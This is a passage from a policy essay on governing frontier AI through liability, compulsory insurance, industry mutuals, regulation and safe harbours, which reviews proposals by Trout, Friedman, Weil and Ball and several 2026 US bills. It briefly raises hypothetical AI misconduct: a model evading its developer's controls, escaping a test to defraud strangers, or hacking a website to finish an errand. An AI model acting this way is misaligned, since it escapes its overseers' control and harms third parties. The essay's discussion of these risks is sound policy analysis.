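In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, vote for its board and receive any surplus. The developers would pay premiums in advance, and the mutual would pay out when one of them caused a disaster. Each member would lose money if another's carelessness led to a disaster, so each would have a reason to insist on inspections. Members also employ the people who understand the technology, and Trout suggests members could lend engineers to the insurer.

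A mutual could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. A developer has to pay for research up front, and competitors can often copy the results. An insurer that covers the whole industry benefits no matter which member uses the results. Trout finds that most well-known cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals.

The pool would take a long time to fill. Five developers like the one in the example would together pay $1 billion a year in fair premiums, so a $20 billion loss in the first year would leave the mutual $19 billion short. It would need reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or a binding promise from its members to pay more after a loss. Such a promise would again defer part of the liability.

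### Making competitors pay the remainder

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should be required to cover the remainder after the event. His model is the state guaranty association, through which American insurers jointly pay the policyholders of a failed insurer.

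If the earlier company, which owns $30 billion, caused a $200 billion disaster, it would pay $30 billion and its competitors would owe the other $170 billion. Four competitors with equal shares would owe $42.5 billion each. An early release that added 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster would raise each competitor's expected cost by $0.85 billion, giving them good reason to object beforehand. Friedman thinks they might agree on common safety practices, pay for outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. They might also insure each other through a mutual, as many large American law firms do, with more cover for members that meet higher standards.

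The company that takes the risk still has only $30 billion to lose. Its choice changes only if its competitors can find out what it is doing and put pressure on it, and each may leave that work to others. Suppose inspections costing $1 billion would prevent the release. The four competitors would save $3.4 billion between them, but a competitor that paid for the inspections by itself would spend $1 billion to save $0.85 billion.

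Trout doubts that charging companies after the event is enough to overcome this free-riding. Since 1975, US nuclear operators have had to help pay for a large accident at any operator's plant, but they began to police each other effectively only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Competitors might also cooperate in harmful ways. Companies that meet to discuss safety can also agree to fix prices or keep out a newcomer. Friedman expects that US competition law would permit genuine safety agreements, but he suggests writing an exemption into the statute to remove doubt. Even a narrow exemption would not stop companies from helping each other hide their failings. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that other nuclear owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Developers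 that shared costs as well as a reputation would have even more reason to stay silent, so a duty to report incidents to the government would matter here too.

To address moral hazard, Friedman would make the company that caused the disaster use up its own money before its competitors pay. He allows that this could be unwise if the company was close to a safety breakthrough, or if a less careful buyer might acquire its staff and technology. The law could then make competitors pay earlier and treat their payments as a loan. He also points out that his scheme would move the unpaid cost from victims to competitors, who are better placed to notice recklessness.

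Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as American deposit insurance charges banks by formula. A developer could lower its share by doing less but not by testing its models better, so the formula would also have to count safety measures to reward care. Friedman also accepts that the scheme does little if courts rarely hold anyone liable.

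### A government fee for harm beyond any insurer's means

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes a compulsory government indemnity for the largest risks. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would cover the liability. If a model had a 0.01 percent chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion. Weil's punitive damages aim to charge the same sum on average, but Trout's fee would be due before training, without waiting for a near miss. The fee could not compensate anyone for human extinction, but it would work as a tax that discouraged the risk.

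A government agency would put a value on each kind of disaster, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the chances. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if experts predict on average that 20 percent of them will put a risk above one in a thousand, and 35 percent do, those 35 percent earn a reward. People tend to think a view is more common if they hold it themselves, so an honest answer usually earns the most, provided that most other respondents are honest too.

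Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would make independent experts the large majority of respondents. He could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, so that they affected only what its competitors paid. He adds heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers to deter developers from agreeing to understate the risk together. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

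The fees would help to pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. In its standard form, the formula sets a project's total funding by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. A project that raises $250,000 from each of four developers gets another $3 million in public money, while one that raises $1 million from a single developer gets none.

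Trout criticises the fees that the US government once charged nuclear operators for a similar indemnity, because they depended on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could lower them only by building a smaller plant. He recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. This would have the same flaw unless the experts also judged each developer's precautions, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

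### When insurers improve care

Whether any of the insurance designs makes companies safer depends on what insurers do. Trout's December 2025 article sets out a framework for predicting this. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that offers AI insurance and has a commercial interest in the answer. AIUC did not fund the article.

The framework has two steps. The first is to ask what already makes companies too careless, because an insurer can improve matters only where something has gone wrong. A lack of assets is the textbook case. Trout adds several others:

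- Companies underinvest in safety research that their competitors can copy.
- One company's disaster could destroy public trust in the whole industry, so each company can rely on the others' caution.
- Companies may expect a government rescue.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and people in general neglect very rare events. Insurers have to plan for them, since European rules require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

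Insurance is less useful for restraining a race to market. Under a fair premium, a company pays for the risk of releasing early, but the reward for being first is no smaller. Trout expects insurers to provide only a minimum standard in such races. An insurer that covers several competitors has no stake in which of them wins, so it can impose the same conditions on all of them.

The second question is whether the insurer will do enough to outweigh moral hazard. It can inspect its clients, vary their premiums, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. Jin and Vasserman, whom Trout cites, found that American drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. But monitoring costs money, and insurers spend more on monitoring a few large clients than many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million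 get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers also tend to do better. Competition can weaken an insurer's efforts, because a rival can take a client after the first insurer has paid to make it safer.

Latent harm is the hardest case, and also the one where deferred liability is most likely to distort decisions. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the mass lawsuits came decades later. By then, raising premiums could not change the behaviour that had caused the harm, and some of the companies no longer existed. Underwriters may also underprice such risks to win business now and leave the claims to their successors. In that case, insurance only shifts the short-term focus from the company to the insurer.

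Some insurance policies cover any incident that occurs during the policy period, however late the claim arrives, while others cover only claims that arrive during that period. A mandate that accepted the second kind could leave victims of latent harm with nothing if the developer had closed and let its cover lapse.

### Why Trout wants a narrow mandate

Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory.

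| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| What the policy covers | Many harms, mostly small | Specific catastrophes |
| Required cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| May insurers exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| May companies insure themselves? | Yes | No |

He expects the broad mandate to achieve little, because insurers would sell many small policies, wait to learn the risk from claims, and exclude the disasters that matter most. Under the narrow mandate, an insurer could not safely wait for its first claim, so it would have to study the danger beforehand.

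The price of a $2 billion policy would give the developer little extra reason to take the precaution. In the $20 billion example, the policy would raise the developer's saving from $30 million to $42 million, but the precaution would cost $100 million. If a company could already pay for the whole disaster, the policy would add nothing to the money at stake. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections, conditions and research. Trout bases his case mainly on these, because he thinks the largest AI companies could pay a claim as big as any that the insurance market could cover.

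Few insurers would want to sell this cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects the market to fail if the required cover is much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten that if they do not, insurers will have to cover the risk jointly at a higher price.

The ban on self-insurance targets captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. If a developer pays a $200 million premium to its own captive, both the premium and any loss stay within the corporate group. The captive also does not assess the risk independently. Trout expects the largest AI companies to use captives if the law allows it, leaving smaller competitors to find cover elsewhere.

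A mutual spreads the loss among companies but keeps it within one industry. If a disaster turned the public against AI, the members would have to pay just as their revenue was falling. This is a good reason for a mutual to buy reinsurance from outside the industry, even at a high price.

### The July 2026 blueprint

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a wider AI insurance market might develop. Four of its authors work at AIUC, and the others include Weil and staff of insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. Not every author endorses every claim.

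Most of the blueprint concerns ordinary losses from AI agents, such as deleted databases and bad financial advice. Insurers already carry much of this risk by accident, because many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI. The blueprint predicts that businesses could buy billions of dollars of explicit cover by 2030. To reach that level, insurers would have to cooperate on collecting incident data, modelling catastrophes, setting standards, writing clear contracts, choosing clients, pricing, monitoring and handling claims. Past claims would be a poor guide to prices, because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. Underwriters would instead test each system and base the premium partly on the results.

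Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from such faults for now. Under that exclusion, a bank could insure against its own mistakes in using an agent, but not against a failure in the underlying model, which the developer is best placed to prevent.

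For catastrophes, the blueprint combines several of the earlier designs. Conventional insurers and a developer-owned mutual would cover the first losses, and the government would cover those too large for private markets. Catastrophe bonds could add to the private money. Investors pay in the full sum at the start and earn high interest, but they lose some or all of that sum if a specified disaster happens. Because the money is already set aside, victims' compensation does not depend on anyone's solvency after the disaster. This protection is expensive, and catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market.

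The government could ask for something in return for its support, such as better security or a contribution to the cost. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce. The blueprint lists strict liability and Friedman's scheme as possible additions. It also notes a disagreement over punitive damages, since limiting them would make the risk easier to insure but Weil wants to expand them.

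### Less harm or less blame

A liability insurer saves money when its client harms fewer people, but also when victims fail to prove their case. Schwarcz and Wolff, whom Trout cites, found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about failures at the companies they insured. Burying this information also keeps other companies from learning how to avoid the same failures. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers and their clients sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and they see no reason why AI would be different.

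Strict liability would reduce this temptation, but a developer could still dispute causation, so it would still have a reason to hide evidence. Trout and colleagues therefore also recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

The choice of liability rule matters even more if one insurer covers the whole industry, as Trout expects under his narrow mandate. In negligence cases, courts judge a company's care largely by what its competitors do. A sole insurer can therefore keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low, and it may resist research that would show that all its clients are careless. Under strict liability, its clients would owe damages regardless of industry standards, so the insurer would save money only by preventing harm or disputing what caused it.

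## The case for controlling conduct before harm occurs

Insurance premiums don't account for harm above a policy's limit or harm for which nobody could sue. Supporters of regulation therefore want the state to decide which precautions developers must take and which models they may release, and to enforce those decisions even if no harm has occurred. They argue that compensation for the worst disasters would come too late to help many victims, and that no developer could pay enough for the threat of liability to prevent such disasters.

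Controlling conduct before harm occurs has support well beyond specialists. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for binding government safety standards backed by compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Even when he vetoed an earlier California bill on AI safety, Governor Gavin Newsom said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, according to the legislative paper *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

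### Shavell's test

In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell asked when liability works better and when regulation does. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when a company knows more than the regulator about its risks and the cost of precautions, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. This mostly favours liability for frontier AI (the most capable models), since developers train the models, see the internal test results and employ many of the leading specialists. But governments have classified information about what terrorists and hostile states might do with a model, and an agency that received incident reports from every developer would learn of failures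 that competitors hide from one another.

A developer may also misjudge the information it has. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns of something like the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the value of the prize tends to win. If several developers have equally dangerous models, the one that most underestimates the danger is the keenest to release its model and the least deterred by the threat of damages.

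Companies' limited ability to pay for harm is a clear reason to prefer regulation to liability, at least for catastrophes. A rule also needs a penalty to enforce it, but the penalty can be much smaller than the harm. In the earlier example, early release gains the company $2 billion and adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster. To deter the release, liability would have to cost the company more than $100 billion ($2 billion ÷ 0.02) if disaster struck, but the company owns only $30 billion. A regulator that banned the release and was certain to detect a violation could deter it with a fine just above $2 billion. If the regulator detected one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, which the company could still pay.

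More generally, a company with assets *y* gives up a gain of *g* only if the chance of losing everything exceeds *g* ÷ *y*, which is about 6.7 percent here. Under liability, that chance is at most the chance of disaster, but under a rule it is the chance of detection, which a government can raise by hiring inspectors.

The chance that an AI company will never be sued is another reason to control conduct before harm occurs. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone whose. Other harms fall on so many people that few of them find it worthwhile to sue, and courts rarely award damages for damage to elections or public debate. Judges have also limited liability for very large harms on the ground that "enormous" liability is unfair. A regulator can act without an injured plaintiff.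 Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects AI harms to be easier to trace than those of climate change, but nobody can link a particular climate loss to one company's emissions, so AI harms could still be hard to trace.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation. Courts act only after an injury, whereas inspectors draw salaries every year and careful companies do the same paperwork as careless ones. This difference matters less for frontier AI because there are so few developers to inspect. Preventing the early release in the example would save society a net $2 billion, enough to pay for a large inspectorate for years. A regulator's mistakes could cost far more than its salaries. Weil, for example, thinks the stricter regulation that followed a 1974 statute almost entirely stifled the development of American nuclear power.

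Shavell concluded that society should generally use both rules and liability. Applied to AI, his test supports rules most strongly for catastrophes, and liability for harms that victims can trace to developers who can afford to compensate them.

### Whether a regulator would know enough

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They see tort law as filling the gap until Congress creates a regulatory system, and supporting that system afterwards. Negligence law already covers some serious cases. For example, if researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a flaw in their containment and damages millions of machines, their company may well be liable.

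Weil would make liability the main instrument and use regulation to fill the gaps. He argues that an agency would have to set the level of care while knowing less than the developers, and before any failure had revealed what a model was like, so some of its rules would be too strict and others too lax. He also argues that developers who expected to pay for the harm would very likely follow the most clearly beneficial rules anyway.

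That last step fails for a company that cannot pay, such as the one with $30 billion, which skips the safety test under strict liability. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance. A developer could not deploy its model unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to insure itself. Weil admits this is "a bit of a hybrid". In practice, the insurer would be granting a licence. Unlike an agency, it would have its own money at stake, but before release it would need much the same knowledge that Weil thinks an agency lacks.

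Weil also says that a jury is better informed than a regulator because it decides after a failure. His scheme limits this advantage by barring the jury from treating the failure itself as evidence of how high the risk was. The jury may still learn from the failure which tests the developer should have run.

The case for liability is stronger on the search for new precautions. Nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably safe at every level of capability, so no list of required practices would be enough, and a company that only has to comply with the list gains nothing by looking for better ones. Yet the same ignorance supports a licensing system, under which a developer may not release a model unless it can show that the model is safe.

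Weil accepts some direct regulation. Developers may be unable to defend their models against a hostile state's hackers, so he would consider security rules and government help. He also sees a gap in liability for models that anyone can download. If such a model helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and the added pressure led an American competitor to release something dangerous, no court would hold the first developer liable.

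### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

Three proposals in Congress would control conduct before harm occurs, and Anthropic has written a fourth. None was law by December 4, 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the first three.

| Proposal | Checks on developers | Power to stop a model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards | Government may block a dangerous model | July version sent to House committees; revised version since put forward |
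| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | No release without approval | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies, applying government standards | Commerce Secretary may block release | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Commerce Department asks a judge | Circulated to lawmakers |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to committee on July 23. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that this version would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks no later than the model's release. Large developers would also have to tell the government about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The forum post *Congress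 moves at tech pace* describes three tiers of developer, starting with anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Trahan's revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, would leave stronger state laws in force.

The July version set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The fines would apply even if no harm occurred, but they are small compared with the gains from release. A company with one continuing violation would take about five and a half years to owe $2 billion. Suspension is the stronger deterrent because it removes the gains from release. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that defied the order would face a fine of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges.

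Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring a licence for each advanced model. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for independent monitors inside AI companies and for a law requiring every company to accept them.

The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test AI models, and would cover models that a company deploys only internally. The bill would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the developer's research. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (November 19, 2026), the sponsors promised civil penalties and described the bill as a minimum that states could exceed. Targeted News Service reported that they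 released draft text on December 2.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE draft also has a clause that would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the final text requires no proof of carelessness, the clause would close the gap that Weil complains of, in which developers are not liable for harm that occurs despite every known precaution. But it would not help victims collect more than the developer owns.

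Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill, whose text had not been published by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that month that the bill would create a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

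Anthropic's draft bill sets a higher threshold for intervention. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its policies sensible.

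Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Much depends on the word "imminent", because a judge could reasonably find that a 2 percent chance of a $200 billion disaster eight years after release is not imminent. The test would then exclude delayed harms, which are also the harms that liability deters least. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same word for its emergency power, but its audits would apply to large developers whether or not a risk was imminent.

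At the end of November, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and still wanted mandatory checks on AI.

### Slow rules and captured regulators

Regulation may come too late as well. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold in those 18 months.

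Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that it leaves technical standards out of the statute. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing verifiers who would judge whether each of the largest developers has an adequate safety plan. Verifiers could then change their tests as the technology changed, without waiting for Congress. Tort law is not much faster. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment often takes years or decades, and that most viable claims create no precedent because they settle before judgment. Weil agrees that Congress should write the liability rules in advance.

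Industry capture is harder to prevent. A regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees, and private verifiers have a reason to please the developers who choose and pay them. Anthropic's draft says payment may not depend on the results, but an evaluator who fears losing next year's contract would still feel pressure to please the developer. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, relies on the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves poor. Revocation may come too late if the first sign of poor work is a catastrophe. The SAFE draft avoids the payment problem by using government evaluators, although they too could grow close to the companies they work inside.

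Companies can also influence laws before they are enacted. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, welcomes a test that courts can enforce, but warns that a company drafting its own rules tends to set a standard it can already meet. Courts offer some protection against this influence, because lobbyists would have to win over judges in many states instead of one agency. But lobbyists can still press legislatures to limit lawsuits, as American business groups have long done.

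### Combining rules and liability

Rules can make lawsuits easier to win. If a developer breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The developer then faces the prospect of damages as well as a fine, which helps deter violations that the regulator would struggle to detect. Under negligence law alone, a developer may avoid investigating a risk because its own records could help a plaintiff later. Rules can prevent this by requiring developers to test models and keep the results.

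Liability, in turn, gives developers a reason to do more than the rules require. Suppose a regulator makes the company with $30 billion run the safety test, and an added 1 percent chance of a $200 billion disaster remains. The company also knows of a precaution, unknown to the regulator, that costs $50 million and would halve the remaining risk, preventing $1 billion of expected harm. Under the rule alone, the company saves nothing by taking the precaution. If it is also strictly liable, the precaution reduces its expected payment by 0.005 × $30 billion, or $150 million, so it takes the precaution. If the precaution cost $200 million, the company would not take it, because it can pay only $30 billion of the damage.

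Congress could pass the two parts together, as the SAFE draft proposes, or separately, as Trahan has proposed with the FRONTIER and CLAIM Acts.

The benefit disappears if compliance with the rules becomes a complete defence. The company in the example would then owe nothing once it had run the required test, so it would skip even the $50 million precaution. Courts usually treat compliance only as evidence of reasonable care, and a victim can still win by showing that the company should have done more. Van der Merwe and colleagues would let legislatures consider a stronger defence to avoid burdening innovation, but they fear it would keep safety practices at the level the rules require.

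## The case for existing law, liability limits and safe harbours

Some people would give developers a complete defence in exchange for safety work, because they expect open-ended liability to stop useful technology. Senior figures in the Trump administration oppose that bargain and most new safety rules. They think existing law already holds developers responsible for the harm they cause.

### The administration's position

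Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to Wright (2026) in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*. Six days later, he accused AI companies of warning about human extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield". In remarks quoted by Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, he said the companies could slow down whenever they wanted and the government would not absolve them of responsibility.

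David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a similar argument that month. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow the development of the most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from competition law or an approval process that would replace product liability. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

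Sacks also fears that approvals would make the United States lose its lead over China. In June, he put that lead at six to nine months and warned that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration could erase it, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The venture capital firm a16z adds that start-ups are less able than their larger rivals to afford audits and impact assessments. It considers existing liability law flexible enough because courts have adapted it to new technologies before.

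Tort law covers every business unless a statute says otherwise, so courts can deal with a new kind of harm before Congress legislates. It leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know their models best, and it does not delay safe models along with dangerous ones. The strength of this case depends heavily on how likely disasters are. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". If he is right, it matters little that a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, and damages for ordinary accidents may be enough.

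Eastland reports that President Trump would also use the Justice Department if models got out of control. In October, his new White House AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, ordered companies to disclose incidents. It also told them to repair any harm or face unspecified consequences.

### Gaps in existing law

Several legal experts doubt that existing law covers the harm AI agents do. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned in October that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it was unsettled whether AI companies had any legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Courts have few precedents for dividing the blame between a developer and the business that uses its model. Open models add more parties that might be blamed. Axios'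 *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a business that builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and harms another company, which might blame the business, the cloud provider or the model's developer.

Product liability, on which Sacks relies, may not apply. According to Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product, and developers argue that state product liability laws do not cover their models. Even if those laws do apply, a developer that designed its model reasonably might owe nothing. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by Dean Ball, explains that influential guidance for judges changed the test for defective designs in 1998. Courts that follow it weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than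 to strict liability.

Bessent's statement that creators should be liable for what they build thus describes a stricter law than the one he relies on. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would come closer. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. From December 9, 2026, the European Union also treats standalone software as a product subject to strict liability. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends, but the EU is enforcing its AI Act as well, so it has not replaced regulation with liability.

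The White House's framework for AI legislation also recommends barring states from holding developers liable when third parties use their systems unlawfully, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* This is consistent with Bessent's position if he means only harm that an AI system does on its own. But it would stop states from making a developer pay when a terrorist uses its model to build a weapon.

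In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this makes regulation unnecessary. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls relying only on liability after the event "in certain respects perverse" for frontier AI, because society depends on the developers to discover the risks. In the earlier example, even strict liability does not stop the company with $30 billion from releasing early. Bessent's refusal to grant a shield preserves whatever deterrence the law already provides without adding to it.

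### Ball's case against tort as the main tool

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball wants to replace some lawsuits with private oversight. He objects to making developers pay in tort when customers misuse a model and injure someone else. But he accepts that developers should bear a meaningful part of the cost of harm from their systems. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, he thinks it would be unjust to leave the whole problem to the police and taxpayers. He would also keep a developer liable if its own model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers.

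Ball compares AI to electricity, railways and telephones. Someone defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and a power company may owe damages if its neglected lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. AI would be harder for courts to handle, because liability often depends on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball imagines that humans are still apes and someone sells water from a spring that gives drinkers full human intelligence. If the seller had to pay for everything the drinkers later did, nobody could stay in that business. A developer of human-level AI would be in the same position, since it could foresee almost any human act.

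Unlike the seller of the water, though, a developer can influence what its users do, by training its model to resist misuse and watching for criminal requests. Ball says developers should do both. He also concedes that many of the industries in his comparison are among the most heavily regulated in America. The comparison therefore supports replacing tort suits with other controls, not doing without controls.

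His other objections concern how tort works in practice:

- Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases happened to reach them.
- Victims receive only about half of the money that tort cases pay out. Lawyers and administration take the rest.
- Plaintiffs pursue whoever has the most money. Manus, an agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball thinks Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit however little it had contributed to the harm.
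- A developer that publishes its model can never match the safeguards of one that keeps control, so a court could always find its care inadequate.

Ball adds that by the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggling to afford or even find insurance. He fears that one bad ruling could delay American AI by far more than a month while China catches up.

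### How a developer would earn and lose protection

Ball's scheme is voluntary and has four steps.

1. A legislature creates a commission of officials and outside appointees. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer chooses one of these bodies, which checks the company against its published safety and security standards and audits it once a year.
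3. A certified developer gets a safe harbour from all tort liability for other people's misuse of its models. It remains liable for its own use of them, and under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection law.
4. The developer loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body revokes it for breaking the standards.

Several private bodies would compete on cost and method, so developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a private body's licence for negligence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose protection. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But the commission might hesitate to use a power that also punishes companies that had done nothing wrong. The threat would also be weak if revocation affected only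 future releases, because a company that caused a disaster would keep its protection for that disaster.

The scheme depends on telling misuse apart from a model's own failures. If a customer orders an agent to steal, the scheme protects the developer. If an agent hacks a website to finish an innocent errand, the customer has not misused it, so the developer should remain liable. Many cases would fall between these, and developers would have a reason to blame the customer.

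Sacks rejects this kind of compromise too. In August, he warned that a self-regulatory body for AI could start with voluntary standards that later became compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

Ball thinks that defending the present law in every state and every court is the riskiest choice for the industry. His Hyperdimensional essay also sketches a system in which AI programs negotiate a contract for each business customer, with more generous terms for a florist than for a hospital. He doesn't expect such contracts to cover catastrophes, for which he suggests technical standards or collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

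### Protections for vaccines, space launches and websites

The same essay lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and internet communications among the technologies that have flourished with liability waivers. The laws behind these waivers differ greatly in what they give companies and what they require.

| Law | Protection | What the company must do | Who pays victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines (1986) | No liability for unavoidable side effects | Obtain a federal licence, make the vaccine properly, give proper warnings and pay a tax on each dose | A fund that the tax finances |
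| Emergency vaccines, including those for COVID (2005) | Immunity from nearly all suits, except for wilful misconduct | Obtain federal approval or emergency authorisation | A federal programme, for deaths and serious injuries |
| Space launches (1988) | Government help with very large claims from bystanders | Obtain a licence and insure against the largest loss that regulators consider probable, up to $500 million | The insurer, then the government up to a limit if Congress provides the money |
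| Internet platforms (1996) | No liability, in most cases, for what users post | Nothing | The user who posted it, if anyone |

Under the space law, launch companies and their customers give up claims against each other, but a bystander can still sue. The company is liable again for losses above the limit of the government's coverage.

Vaccine makers have much stronger protection, but regulators check their products first and victims can claim from public funds. Ball reports that the childhood vaccine programme delivers about 85 percent of its spending to victims, compared with about half in tort cases. His own scheme would have private bodies check developers, but it has no fund for the people whose lawsuits it would end.

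Section 230, the law on internet platforms, requires the least in return and is the hardest to extend to AI. It protects a website from liability for other people's words, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries because they were an expression of its own business. American courts do not have to follow the ruling, but they are familiar with the distinction between carrying someone else's words and publishing your own.

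### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which would have protected developers on easier terms than Ball's. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. Their developers would not have been liable for "critical harms" if they met two conditions.

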